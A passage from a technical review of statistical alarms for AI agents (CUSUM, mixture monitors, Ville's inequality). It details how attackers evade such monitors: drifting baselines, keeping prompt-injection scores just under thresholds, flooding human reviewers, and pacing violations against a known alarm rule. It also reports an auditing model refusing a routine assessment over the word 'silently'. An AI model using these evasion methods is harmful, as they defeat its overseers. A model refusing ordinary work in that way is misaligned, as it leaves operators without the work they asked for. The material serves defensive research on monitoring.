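Any baseline updated with accepted data has this weakness. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that stores the average of n past data points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that average. The attacker always submits a point at the edge of this range, which the detector accepts, moving the average towards the point by r/n.

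If the detector keeps n fixed by discarding old data, i attack points move the average by i/n times r. If it keeps all its data, each new point has less effect, and the average moves by at most log(1 + i/n) times r. With n = 1,000, moving the average by 3r takes 3,000 points if old data is discarded and at least 19,000 if it is kept. But a detector that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

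Limiting the attacker's share of the data is a stronger defence. If a fraction ν of the points comes from the attacker, honest points keep pulling the average back, and its expected movement is at most ν/(1 − ν) times r. At 5%, that is about 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. This limit doesn't protect ConfGuard, because an attacker on the sensor channel can alter every window.

The self-starting form of CUSUM, discussed in *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), also learns as it runs, updating its estimates of the normal average and spread with each reading. It therefore comes to treat a slow enough shift as normal.

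Some monitors adjust the alarm threshold instead, to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studied one that raises its threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each step without an alarm. With a target alarm rate of 10% and the settings in Atarmla's simulations, a permanent jump of one standard deviation in the scores causes 20 extra alarms before the rate returns to 10%. A steady drift of 0.001 standard deviations per step raises the rate to 12% and keeps it there, however far the scores move.

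Atarmla also proves a limit for all detectors. If a monitor must treat any drift of up to v per step as normal, it can't reliably detect a fault that moves at up to 2v. For example, if normal drift is down at v while the fault pushes up at 2v, the result looks the same as normal drift up at v.

The same reasoning applies to the engine clock. Even with perfect predictions and no tolerance, it would have to accept false readings that made a healthy engine appear to lose one cycle of remaining life for each cycle it ran, because a real engine can wear out at that rate. Lowering the apparent remaining life from 125 cycles to 53 would then take 72 windows, compared with about 17 under the actual tolerance. The physical rule slows the attacker, but noise in the predictions removes much of that delay.

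A fixed reference from a trusted source, such as the last inspection by a person, can't be shifted in this way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) similarly recommends comparing a language-model application's current inputs with a "golden" reference built from training data or a curated validation set. Such a reference still goes out of date, as the 50-cycle inspections showed, so someone has to keep renewing it.

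### Escalation as the attacker's goal

An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues designed false readings to push the score above the threshold, and the monitor escalated 96.1% of cases. The agent did nothing wrong but got almost no useful work done. Each escalation took half an hour of a planner's time, at $45, so the attack cost about $43 per decision.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) used the same idea against chatbots, causing their safety filters to block legitimate requests. Those attacks were meant to be stealthy, but forced escalation on ConfGuard is easy to notice because it raises the escalation rate far above normal. Arunkumar and colleagues propose an alarm on the fleet-wide escalation rate but haven't tested one.

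An attacker can also hide a harmful action by flooding human reviewers with harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer of a coding agent's actions who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. The attacker places one malicious action after many harmless ones. If the agent's guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything. These numbers depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, which no study of real reviewers has confirmed.

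*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can turn review into a reflex. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* reports that Google DeepMind researchers list approval fatigue among the traps for AI agents.

ConfGuard doesn't limit how many cases it sends to people, and neither does the prototype in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), which protects agents that sign transactions. An operator who sets a limit must decide what happens to the cases above it. If the agent handles them alone, an attacker can use up the limit first and then send the harmful case. If they wait in a queue, a warning about a failing engine may be delayed too.

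## Weak injected instructions spread along an agent's trajectory

ConfGuard can check predictions against a physical rule. No such rule limits what a coding agent may read in a file or on a web page, so a monitor has to score the text itself. That text may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker planted for the agent to follow as if it came from the user.

Most detectors score one message or one tool output at a time. An attacker can spread an injected instruction over several points in the agent's trajectory (the full record of what it reads and does), so that no single piece scores high enough to raise an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of the pieces, but false alarms build up over a long trajectory. If each of K harmless steps has an independent probability α of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^K (*When Local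 Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, 2026). With α at 1%, a harmless trajectory of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested whether CUSUM can find such injections by adding up the weak scores.

### Attacks made without access to the detectors

Corll divides a trajectory into events, such as a user message, a tool's output or an inserted piece of text. Two detectors score each event from 0 to 1, and the event receives the higher score. One detector is a simple classifier of short character sequences. The other converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with stored examples. An event raises an alarm on its own if its score reaches 0.50. Corll did not adjust the detectors or this threshold in response to the results.

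For the main tests, Corll inserted instructions into clean trajectories from an agent benchmark. A program revised each insertion until a separate language model rated it mildly suspicious at most. The program had no access to the two detectors under test, so it could not keep revising the text until they missed it. A third model checked that each insertion contained a real instruction tied to an action in the trajectory, because an insertion without an instruction would also score low for suspicion.

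For comparison, Corll put the same number of harmless insertions into other clean trajectories. The main measure is the rise in S, which is its highest value with the insertions minus its highest value without them. Corll subtracted the second value because the trajectories chosen for the attacks tended to have a higher S than the others before anything was added. Corll also measured the rise in the peak, the highest score of any single event. If the attacks had raised the peak as clearly as they raised S, one conspicuous insertion per trajectory could have explained the result.

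Corll reports most results as an AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless case, counting ties as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The first test used nine attacks that were concentrated in a few events and 40 clean trajectories. Single-event scores had an AUC of 0.766, and the highest value of S in each trajectory had an AUC of 0.858, a difference of 0.092 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.155). But the highest single-event score in each trajectory reached 0.828, so about two thirds of the gain came without any accumulation. CUSUM adds little when one event already stands out, and the other 0.031 could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.033 to 0.100.

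### The band between the allowance and the event threshold

Corll sets the allowance κ to the median score of harmless events, which is about 0.43 in the main tests. Only a score above 0.43 raises S, and a score of 0.50 or more sets off the single-event alarm. An insertion that avoids that alarm can therefore add at most 0.07. Here is S after each of four consecutive events:

| Score of each event | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
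|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forty events at 0.41 would also leave S at zero.

Two harmless events at 0.40 between insertions subtract 0.06 from S, which is more than the 0.04 that one insertion at 0.47 adds. If two such events separate each insertion from the next, S never gets above 0.04.

In two of Corll's earlier runs, the AUC for S varied with the band in which the insertions scored. It was 0.463, no better than guessing, when they scored between 0.41 and 0.46 and κ was 0.451, and 0.75 when they scored between 0.47 and 0.49.

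### One kind of action where it worked

In the main test, the attacker wants agents that handle code repositories to send the code to an outside address. Corll made 24 insertions, four in each of six trajectories. One insertion scored above 0.50, so Corll removed its trajectory from the test, and the checking model rejected another trajectory. That left four attacks from three tasks.

The four attacks raised S by 0.008, 0.033, 0.051 and 0.143, while six harmless controls raised it by a median of 0.015. The attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 attack-control pairs, an AUC of 0.708. For the rise in the peak, the AUC was only 0.417, so the gain in S did not come from one conspicuous insertion in each trajectory.

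These results are weak evidence. S rose more in two of the six controls than in three of the four attacks. Even if all ten trajectories were independent, attacks with no effect would produce at least 17 wins out of 24 about 18% of the time. Corll calls the result descriptive and does not test whether 0.708 differs reliably from 0.417.

Corll then tried a wider range of actions, including downloads and file operations. Three attacks remained after the checks, and none raised S. The harmless insertions raised it by a median of 0.024, so the AUC fell to 0.167. The detectors scored nearly every action on this test at about 0.42, whether or not it was part of an attack. Some harmless requests to read a repository scored higher than the attacker's downloads.

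Corll tried values of the allowance κ from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none at which the attacks raised S more than the controls did. At 0.25, the trajectories with attacks had a higher total S (AUC 0.889), but this was because they were longer and had higher scores before the insertions, so an alarm with that setting would mostly detect long tasks.

### Why adding up cannot create a margin

Corll concludes that accumulating scores amplifies the average margin by which an attack's events score above harmless ones, but cannot create that margin. Because independent noise partly cancels in a sum, four insertions can make the attack about twice as clear as one. If the margin is zero, the summed margin is also zero, however many insertions there are.

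Corll's earlier paper, *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), fits this account. Its method looked for suspicious phrases in conversations and combined the highest score with a bonus for repeated matches. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll had built nearly all of those attacks from sentences in the categories that the method looks for, so each turn contained something it could count. It caught none of the attacks in two other sets, which used innocuous language. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a CUSUM monitor for chatbots failed in a similar way, catching 12.1% of successful attacks and flagging 15.1% of the other conversations.

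The principle is arithmetic and doesn't depend on Corll's small sample. The experiment adds an example of a real detector that had a margin for one kind of action and none for others. Another detector could have a margin for different actions. Corll's original detector was weak, and when Corll replaced one of its two parts with a better one, CUSUM's advantage over single-event scores in the first test shrank from 0.137 to 0.092.

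Corll also sets no alarm threshold h, so the experiment does not give an operator the average time between false alarms or the detection delay needed to work out the undetected harm. The simulated attacker does not know κ or the detectors, so it cannot deliberately keep its scores below κ.

### Three tasks, however many runs

Corll could have made the sample look larger by running four AI models on the same three tasks and reporting 12 results. These results would not be independent, because a task that happens to produce high scores will tend to do so for all four models. Counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence is called pseudo-replication, a term from ecology, where Stuart Hurlbert described the problem in 1984.

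*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two sources of error. For M tasks with N runs each, the standard error of the average result is

√( B²/M + W²/(MN) ),

where B is the standard deviation between tasks and W is the standard deviation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose B and W are both 0.3 (invented numbers). With three tasks, the standard error is 0.24 for one run each, 0.19 for four runs each and 0.17 for a hundred. Someone who treated the 12 runs as independent would report 0.12.

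Better statistics can't make up for such a small sample. With three attack tasks and six controls, the lowest p-value a rank test can give is 1/84, or about 1.2%, which requires every attack to score above every control. Corll found only four suitable tasks in the benchmark, three of which had enough actions for four insertions, and found no other source that offered more. A stronger test would require writing new tasks.

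Some other agent studies account for this. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs of each task before comparing methods, and calculates uncertainty across the 93 to 100 tasks. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) groups runs that share the same altered tool or test case. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), grouping results by dataset made some standard errors up to 2.9 times larger.

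Corll is also the only author, and outsiders cannot recheck the scores because the underlying texts are not public. Two separate reimplementations reproduced the first test's calculations from those scores, which rules out most arithmetic errors but not errors in the scoring.

### Later results

No other group appears to have repeated Corll's experiment. The closest result on AI agents shows that adding up scores can fail even when there is a margin. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score how each new piece of text changes an agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), then add up the scores over the trajectory. In a preliminary test on one model, the AUC was 0.83 for single pieces of text but 0.41 for the sum, which is worse than guessing.

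The sum failed because harmless text had a negative average score, so the total fell from the start and an attack later in the trajectory could not bring it back up. A CUSUM would have avoided some of this by resetting to zero whenever the total went negative, but Wang and colleagues used a plain sum.

In the main test on the same model, correcting the average raised the AUC for whole trajectories only from 0.712 to 0.750. The researchers then also removed the main differences between harmless pieces of text, such as whether a piece came from the user or from a tool. This raised the AUC to 0.958, although single pieces were no easier to classify than before. Across six models, the corrected monitor caught 60% to 85% of these attacks with no false alarms in 40 harmless trajectories per model. The attacks follow public benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence of how the monitor would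 perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

This result makes Corll's failed test harder to interpret. Changing κ shifts every score by the same amount, much like correcting the average. Corll did not correct for the type of action, even though harmless reads scored higher than the attacker's downloads. Correcting for it might reveal a margin that isn't visible in the raw scores, or there might be no margin.

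Accumulation also helped in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which simulated company security logs. Each attack left three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, on the same person's account or service. Fixed detection rules caught 25% of the attacks, while a method that added up the anomalies and gave rare ones more weight caught 70% but raised 30 false alarms a day. In *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), CUSUM had the best overall recall against groups of agents that split up the scouting of a target. A detector fitted to known strategies caught all of them but only 3% of unfamiliar ones.

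*DriftNet* (2026) trains a monitor on whole trajectories instead of adding up scores. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki trained their own version of DriftNet and several simpler detectors on *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of synthetic trajectories in which about one attack in five has no obvious cue. None of these detectors did better than guessing on trajectories from a second benchmark.

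Abbasi and colleagues also show that a detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879 on the data it was built for, well above Corll's 0.708, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised about 12 false alarms for every real one.

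## Tool-using agents under a monitor that tests many rates at once

Corll's detectors had to judge how suspicious a piece of text looked before anyone knew what the agent would do with it. A monitor can instead wait until a task ends and record whether something bad happened, such as a payment to the wrong account. This approach requires a reliable check of each outcome. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes such a monitor and proves a limit on how many bad outcomes an attacker can cause under it.

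Singh first proves that a one-off test cannot bound what happens after it ends, because an attacker can wait until the system passes before interfering. This is true however strict the test is, as long as clean systems still pass it. The monitor therefore runs throughout deployment.

### Averaging over many rates

The operator chooses the number of tasks, H, and a reference rate p0, the rate of bad events it accepts as normal. After each task, the monitor records a 1 for a bad event and a 0 otherwise. To test for a higher rate r, it keeps a likelihood ratio that starts at 1. A bad event multiplies the ratio by r/p0, and a clean task multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p0). CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same factors.

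The operator doesn't know which r the attacker will choose. A mixture monitor therefore keeps a ratio L(r) for each of H rates, evenly spaced between p0 and 1, and averages them:

rⱼ = p0 + j(1 − p0)/(H + 1), for j = 1 to H

M = (L(r₁) + … + L(r_H)) / H.

When M reaches 1/α, the operator stops the agent permanently. Here α is the largest acceptable probability of ever stopping an honest agent.

With 24 tasks, p0 = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the 24 rates range from 0.088 to 0.962, and the agent has to stop when M reaches 20. A bad event in the first task raises M from 1 to 10.5. Another in the second task raises it to 138, which ends the run. If the first task is clean, M falls to 0.5.

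### Ville's inequality

Suppose an honest agent causes a bad event with probability p0 in each task. The average factor for any rate r is then

p0 · r/p0 + (1 − p0) · (1 − r)/(1 − p0) = r + (1 − r) = 1,

so each likelihood ratio, and therefore M, stays level on average. If the agent's true rate is below p0, M tends to fall. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, can't borrow, and plays only fair or losing games.

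Markov's inequality implies that at any given moment, the probability that the gambler has 20 or more is at most 1/20. That bound isn't enough for a monitor that checks M after every task, since each check is another chance for a false alarm. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that the probability that M ever reaches 20, across all the checks, is at most 1/20.

This is because the gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to quit. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20, and this happens with probability P. The average final amount is then at least 20P, but it can't exceed the starting amount of 1, so P is at most 1/20. The tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the probability of a bad event, given everything that has happened before, never exceeds p0.

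Averaging many such ratios preserves the guarantee. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces this "method of mixtures" to Wald in 1945 and Herbert Robbins in 1970.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. CUSUM doesn't meet this standard, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Repeating an ordinary test also makes false alarms much more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran a rolling z-test, a common choice, on streams of AI evaluations in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a test based on Ville's inequality did so on about 3%.

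### The square-root bound

Let K be the number of bad events and T the number of tasks by the time the agent stops or reaches the end. Singh's Proposition 1 states that for H of at least 8,

K − p0 · T ≤ √( ½H (log(H/α) + ε) ) + 1, where ε = (1 − p0)/(4p0).

The left side is the excess, the number of bad events beyond what the operator accepts as normal. Apart from the logarithm, it can grow no faster than the square root of H, like the total damage of a covert attacker. But this bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, not just on average.

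The proof starts from the fact that M is below 1/α if the agent is still running after t tasks. M is the average of H positive likelihood ratios, one for each rate, so each ratio is below H/α. At least one of the H rates is close to the observed rate K/t, whose likelihood ratio is exp(t · D), where D is the KL divergence between the observed rate and p0. So t · D is below log(H/α) + ε, where ε allows for the gaps between the rates. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at least twice the square of the difference between K/t and p0, which gives the square root in the bound. The final 1 in the bound counts the bad event that triggers the stop.

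The proof uses only the counts K and t, so it makes no difference whether the attacker knows the rule or can see M.

In one of Singh's settings, language models plan the movements of two simulated robots. The robots came closer together than a set distance in 9 of 40 calibration runs without an attack, so p0 is 0.225. With α = 0.05, the bound on the excess of such events is 21.6 over 100 tasks (0.22 per task) and 257 over 10,000 (0.026 per task). Including the events the operator accepts as normal, the robots could come too close in up to 44 of 100 tasks, but only about 2,507 of 10,000.

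### What happens when the monitor tests one rate

A simpler monitor keeps only one likelihood ratio, for a fixed rate. Suppose the operator in the robot simulation tunes it to 0.88. A bad event then adds log(0.88/0.225), or 1.36, to the logarithm of the ratio, and a clean task subtracts log(0.775/0.12), or 1.87. These balance when the rate of bad events is

1.87 / (1.36 + 1.87) ≈ 0.58.

At any steady rate of bad events below 0.58, the evidence against the attacker tends to shrink, even though the rate may be more than twice the accepted one. This 0.58 plays the same role as κ in CUSUM. At a steady rate of 0.40, at least 74% of runs never set off the alarm, however long they last. The average excess over the accepted rate is at least 0.13 bad events per task, or 1,300 over 10,000 tasks, and the attacker doesn't have to watch the monitor to achieve this.

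The size of this problem depends on the rate the operator chooses, and 0.88 is an extreme choice. Singh took it from the certification tests and says it is not a proposed safety threshold. The table shows the alarm rules for several choices of this rate, all with p0 = 0.225 and α = 0.05. The first column of numbers gives how many bad events in a row stop a new run, and the others give the largest excess any sequence of outcomes can reach.

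| Monitor | Bad events in a row | Largest excess, 100 tasks | Largest excess, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.88 | 3 | 36.5 | 3,527 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 6 | 12.5 | 833 |
| Fixed at 0.235 | 69 | 54 | 103 |
| Mixture | 3 | 14.2 | about 160 |

Singh's optimised attacks on the first and last of these monitors average 35.22 and 13.73 over 100 tasks.

An operator who knows the number of tasks can find a single rate that limits the excess slightly better than the mixture does. But the single-rate monitor that does best over 10,000 tasks stops a blatant attacker only after 69 bad events in a row. The mixture is close to the best in the table for both lengths and reacts to a blatant attack after three events, so the operator doesn't have to guess how the attacker will behave.

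### Forty-eight live deployments

Singh tested both kinds of monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated tools. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini and handled banking tasks. A second model, gpt-5.6-luna, acted as the attacker and decided before each task whether to plant an instruction in the text the agent would read. The agent committed a violation if it sent more than ten units of money to the attacker's account or changed the password to one the attacker wanted. A separate program checked the final state of the account.

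Each of 48 matched sets contained four deployments of the same 24 tasks. One had no monitor, one had the mixture and one had a fixed monitor tuned to a rate of 0.5. The fourth had no attacker, and both monitors ran on it to check for false alarms. When monitored, the attacker knew the monitor's exact rule and saw its current statistic and the outcome of every earlier task. Both monitors used p0 = 0.05 and α = 0.05.

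| Deployment | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no monitor | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Attacked, fixed monitor | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 |
| Attacked, mixture monitor | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 |
| No attacker, both monitors | 0 of 48 | 0 | 24.00 |

The mixture allowed 0.90 fewer violations per run than the fixed monitor, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.35. Singh had registered this comparison in advance.

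The square-root bound doesn't explain the result, because it is too loose for such short runs. With these settings it allows an excess of 12.4 in 24 tasks, which is more than the attacker achieved without any monitor. The alarm rules themselves are much stricter. M depends only on the number of tasks and the number of violations so far, so a few deadlines describe the whole rule. The agent has to stop if a violation comes no later than the task shown:

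| Violation | Mixture stops the run up to task | Fixed monitor stops the run up to task |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 8 | 9 |
| Fourth | 13 | 13 |
| Fifth | 20 | 18 |
| Sixth | 24 | 22 |

An attacker can therefore cause at most six violations under the mixture and seven under the fixed monitor. The fixed monitor is slightly stricter at first, but the mixture is stricter later. This fits Singh's replays of earlier attacks that lasted only four or eight tasks, where the mixture did no better than the fixed monitor. Over four tasks, both reduced violations from 2.00 to 1.56 per run. Over eight tasks, violations from one set of attacks fell from 1.72 per run to 1.54 with the fixed monitor and 1.58 with the mixture.

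The attacking model also used a poor strategy. Its planted instructions worked about half the time, and Singh calculates that an ideal attacker with the same success rate would average 5.62 violations under the mixture and 5.92 under the fixed monitor. That would reduce the mixture's advantage from 0.90 violations to 0.30. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that either monitor can restrain an attacker who sees its statistic than that the mixture is much better than a reasonably tuned fixed monitor.

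Singh, the only author, has not released the code or the records of individual runs, so outsiders can't check the experiment. It also covers only one agent, one attacking model and one kind of planted instruction.

### Detection and lost work

The mixture cut violations by 68%, but it also cut the number of tasks carried out by almost half. Without a monitor, half of all tasks ended in a violation. At that rate, the 12.21 tasks carried out under the mixture would have produced 6.1 violations. By this estimate, the shorter runs account for 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the attacker's greater restraint accounts for the other 2.3.

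The mixture allowed fewer violations in total than the fixed monitor, but more per task carried out (0.31 versus 0.28). The attacker planted instructions in 68% of tasks under the mixture and 58% under the fixed monitor, so the mixture's lower total came from stopping runs sooner.

An operator could get much of the same reduction by stopping every agent after 12 tasks, which would leave about 6 violations in an attacked run. But this would also halve the work of honest agents, whereas the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the honest ones.

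The honest runs were an easy test, though, because they contained no violations in 1,152 tasks. M could only fall, and neither monitor could have raised a false alarm. An agent that makes mistakes at close to the reference rate would be a harder test. For the robot setting with 100 tasks, Singh calculates a false-alarm probability of 3.3% if the true rate is exactly 0.225, and 0.14% if it is 0.10.

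Whether stopping the agent is worthwhile also depends on the work it leaves undone. An attacker who only wants to put the agent out of service could do so with two early violations. The limit on harm also holds only if the stop is permanent. If the operator restarts the agent with M reset to 1 and the attacker still has access, the attacker can cause up to six more violations in the next 24 tasks.

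### Credit for a clean record

Unlike CUSUM, Singh's monitor has no reset, so every clean task lowers M. In the banking test, two violations in a row are enough to trigger the alarm at the start of a run, but if an attacker first behaved for 16 tasks, it would take six. The bound on the total still holds, but it gives little protection against a late burst.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) offers a general way to restore the reset. M is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average, if nothing is wrong, is at most 1 whenever someone stops to look. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every step, in case the misbehaviour begins there, and adds them up or takes the largest. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the method as a generalisation of CUSUM that can also average over many possible forms of misbehaviour.

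The false-alarm guarantee is then weaker. An e-detector starts a new e-process at each step, and each is worth at most 1 on average, so their sum at a false alarm can't average more than the number of steps taken. If the alarm requires a sum of 480, false alarms are therefore at least 480 steps apart on average. For 24 tasks, this is roughly comparable to a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the same 24 rates as before, this alarm would fire at the third violation in a row, however long the agent had behaved well beforehand.

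An operator who expects a fixed number of tasks and wants to limit the total can use Singh's version. An e-detector is better suited to an agent that runs indefinitely and may be hijacked at any time, but the operator has to accept occasional false alarms.

### Slack in the reference rate

The bound limits events beyond those expected at rate p0, but the damage that matters is the number of events beyond what a clean system would have caused. If the clean rate is lower than p0, the attacker can also cause up to (p0 − clean rate) × H extra events, which grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

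In a later series of robot runs without an attack, 6 of 39 (15.4%) had a bad event, compared with the reference rate of 22.5%. If 15.4% is the true rate, the gap between the two rates leaves room for about 710 extra events over 10,000 tasks, nearly three times the 257 in the bound. In the banking test, honest agents caused no violations, but the monitor accepted a rate of 5%. An attacker who stays at 5% could cause 500 violations in 10,000 tasks while M tends to fall.

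Justifying a lower p0 takes more evidence. In an earlier banking test, Singh saw no violations in 20 clean tasks and set p0 to 16.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 370 clean tasks without a violation. If the operator sets p0 below the true violation rate on clean tasks, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds, and over a long deployment the monitor will probably stop an honest agent.

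The clean rate may also change. In the robot simulation, bad events occurred in 9 of 40 calibration runs but only 1 of 32 later runs with an inactive attacker, and Singh could not find the reason. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which tests many thresholds at once to detect the theft of an AI model's parameters, has a related limitation. Its baseline comes from a period when the operator knows the server is clean, and its guarantee covers only later changes on the same model, hardware and software.

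### Outcomes the monitor can trust

All of Singh's guarantees cover only recorded events, so they depend on correct labels. If the check misses half of the violations at random, the true total can be about twice what the monitor records. An attacker who can tell which violations the check will miss can do any amount of harm undetected.

Labels can also report violations that didn't happen. In Singh's first banking campaign, a set-up mistake made the security check report a violation in all 37 tasks in which the attacker did nothing. With those labels and the settings of the live test, the mixture monitor would have stopped an honest agent at its second task.

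Many tasks have no outcome as easy to check as a bank balance, so operators often ask another AI model to judge the result. The judge's standards may change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. To detect this, *Who Drifted* regularly tests the judge on items with trusted labels. With one such item for every five ordinary ones, the test detected all three kinds of change in the judge at least 97% of the time on one dataset, and 83% to 100% of the time on another. The test works only if the trusted items resemble the cases an attacker would exploit.

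Even with perfect labels, the monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, which is too late if a single act does irreversible harm. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes an alarm based on Ville's inequality that uses a risk score for each of an agent's steps. It can interrupt the agent after a document search or a tool call, before the final answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) examines a similar approach that compares, after each step, how likely a second model's scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs. The exact guarantee requires knowing the true distributions of these scores. Earlier alarms therefore have the same problem as in Corll's experiment, because they depend on a detector that scores harmful steps higher than harmless ones.

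Counting violations also ignores their size. A transfer of 11 units and one of 11,000 each count as one event, as each flag did in the 3-of-10 rule. Confidence sequences partly fix this. A confidence sequence is a range for an average that, with probability 1 − α, contains the true value at every step. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains how to build one by testing every candidate average at once and keeping those not ruled out.

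The method works for any score between 0 and 1, so an operator could score each task by its loss as a fraction of a maximum loss and stop the agent when the whole confidence range for the average score lies above the accepted average. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a version that allows the average to change over time in any way, as it would under an attacker who adapts. The operator still needs a firm cap on the loss from one task, such as a transfer limit, to set the loss that scores 1.

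## Which properties of the detector and the harm do not carry over to AI agents

Alarms in physical plants depend on a good model of normal behaviour, noise that averages out, harm that builds up gradually and a record that never restarts. All four may be missing with an AI agent. CUSUM's arithmetic holds for any stream of scores, but without these conditions it supports much weaker conclusions about false alarms and undetected harm.

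### No equations for normal behaviour

The designer of the reactor alarm could look up a threshold in a table, because the plant's equations determine how large the residuals are when nothing is wrong. No equations predict which file a coding agent will open next. Its normal behaviour varies with the task, the user and the version of the model, so an operator has to estimate it from past runs. (ConfGuard's physical rule spares it part of this problem.)

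*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by comparing its defence with a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses to which a program should return. A computer can check that the two copies match, but malicious intent cannot be checked this way because it depends on what a series of actions means.

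The ShadowMem system keeps a written summary of security-relevant events instead of the running total that CUSUM keeps. A language model updates the summary at each step, then uses it to approve or reject the agent's next action. The summary can record that the agent has read confidential data, which a running total can't. But ShadowMem has no κ or h from which a designer could calculate the average time between false alarms. Benign utility, which measures how well the agent still does honest work, was 94.4% in one test. In another it was 73.0%, about the same as with no defence. These results are for whole tasks, so they don't show how often ShadowMem would interrupt a much longer run.

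*AgentDrift* labels every step of 12,536 synthetic trajectories, including two kinds that are harmless but look suspicious. In 1,500 trajectories, legitimate content resembles an attack, and in another 1,500, the agent reads an injected instruction and refuses to follow it. The language model that screened the dataset misclassified the legitimate look-alikes. A simple classifier flagged the refusals at nearly twice the rate of ordinary benign trajectories.

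With a cumulative alarm, errors like these could add up. An agent that reads hundreds of web pages and refuses every injection might still push S over the threshold. The dataset's trajectories average fewer than six steps, which is too short to measure how often this would happen.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a simple form of accumulation. A language model rates certain actions as benign, suspicious or malicious before they execute. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones will flag the run. The count of suspicious verdicts never goes down, so it works like a cumulative alarm with no allowance.

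Counting suspicious verdicts was clearly useful on 149 test runs of recorded workplace tasks, where it added eight detections and one false alarm. It did more harm than good on a separate set of 74 validation runs, adding two detections but also five false alarms, because some harmless runs drew suspicion repeatedly.

False alarms would also become more likely as runs get longer. Suppose the auditor has a 5% chance of finding each harmless action suspicious, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance of collecting at least three suspicious verdicts is then 0.6% in a run with eight audited actions and 46% in a run with 50. An allowance would let old suspicions fade, but to set it, the operator has to know how much suspicion is normal for the task.

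Separate baselines for each kind of task would help, as long as the operator renews them when the model changes. Knowing the task may not be enough to prevent false alarms with a new model. In Zhang and colleagues' validation set, 32 of the 51 tasks had also appeared in the tuning data, but with different models as the agent. The auditor wrongly flagged 24.2% of the 33 harmless validation runs, compared with 7.5% of harmless runs during tuning. The validation sample is small, so the change of model may not explain the increase.

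### Errors that don't average out

Adding up scores works because the noise in separate steps partly cancels. A language-model monitor may instead make the same mistake throughout a trajectory. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, the auditing model refused to assess an action because the task asked the agent to take screenshots "silently", and it stopped refusing when they removed that word. The task description is part of every audit, so one word can affect all the verdicts in a run.

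A small correlation is enough to limit what accumulation can achieve. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of σ, misbehaviour raises the average score by μ, and any two scores from the same trajectory have a correlation of ρ. Over n steps, misbehaviour raises the sum by nμ. The variance of the sum is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²,

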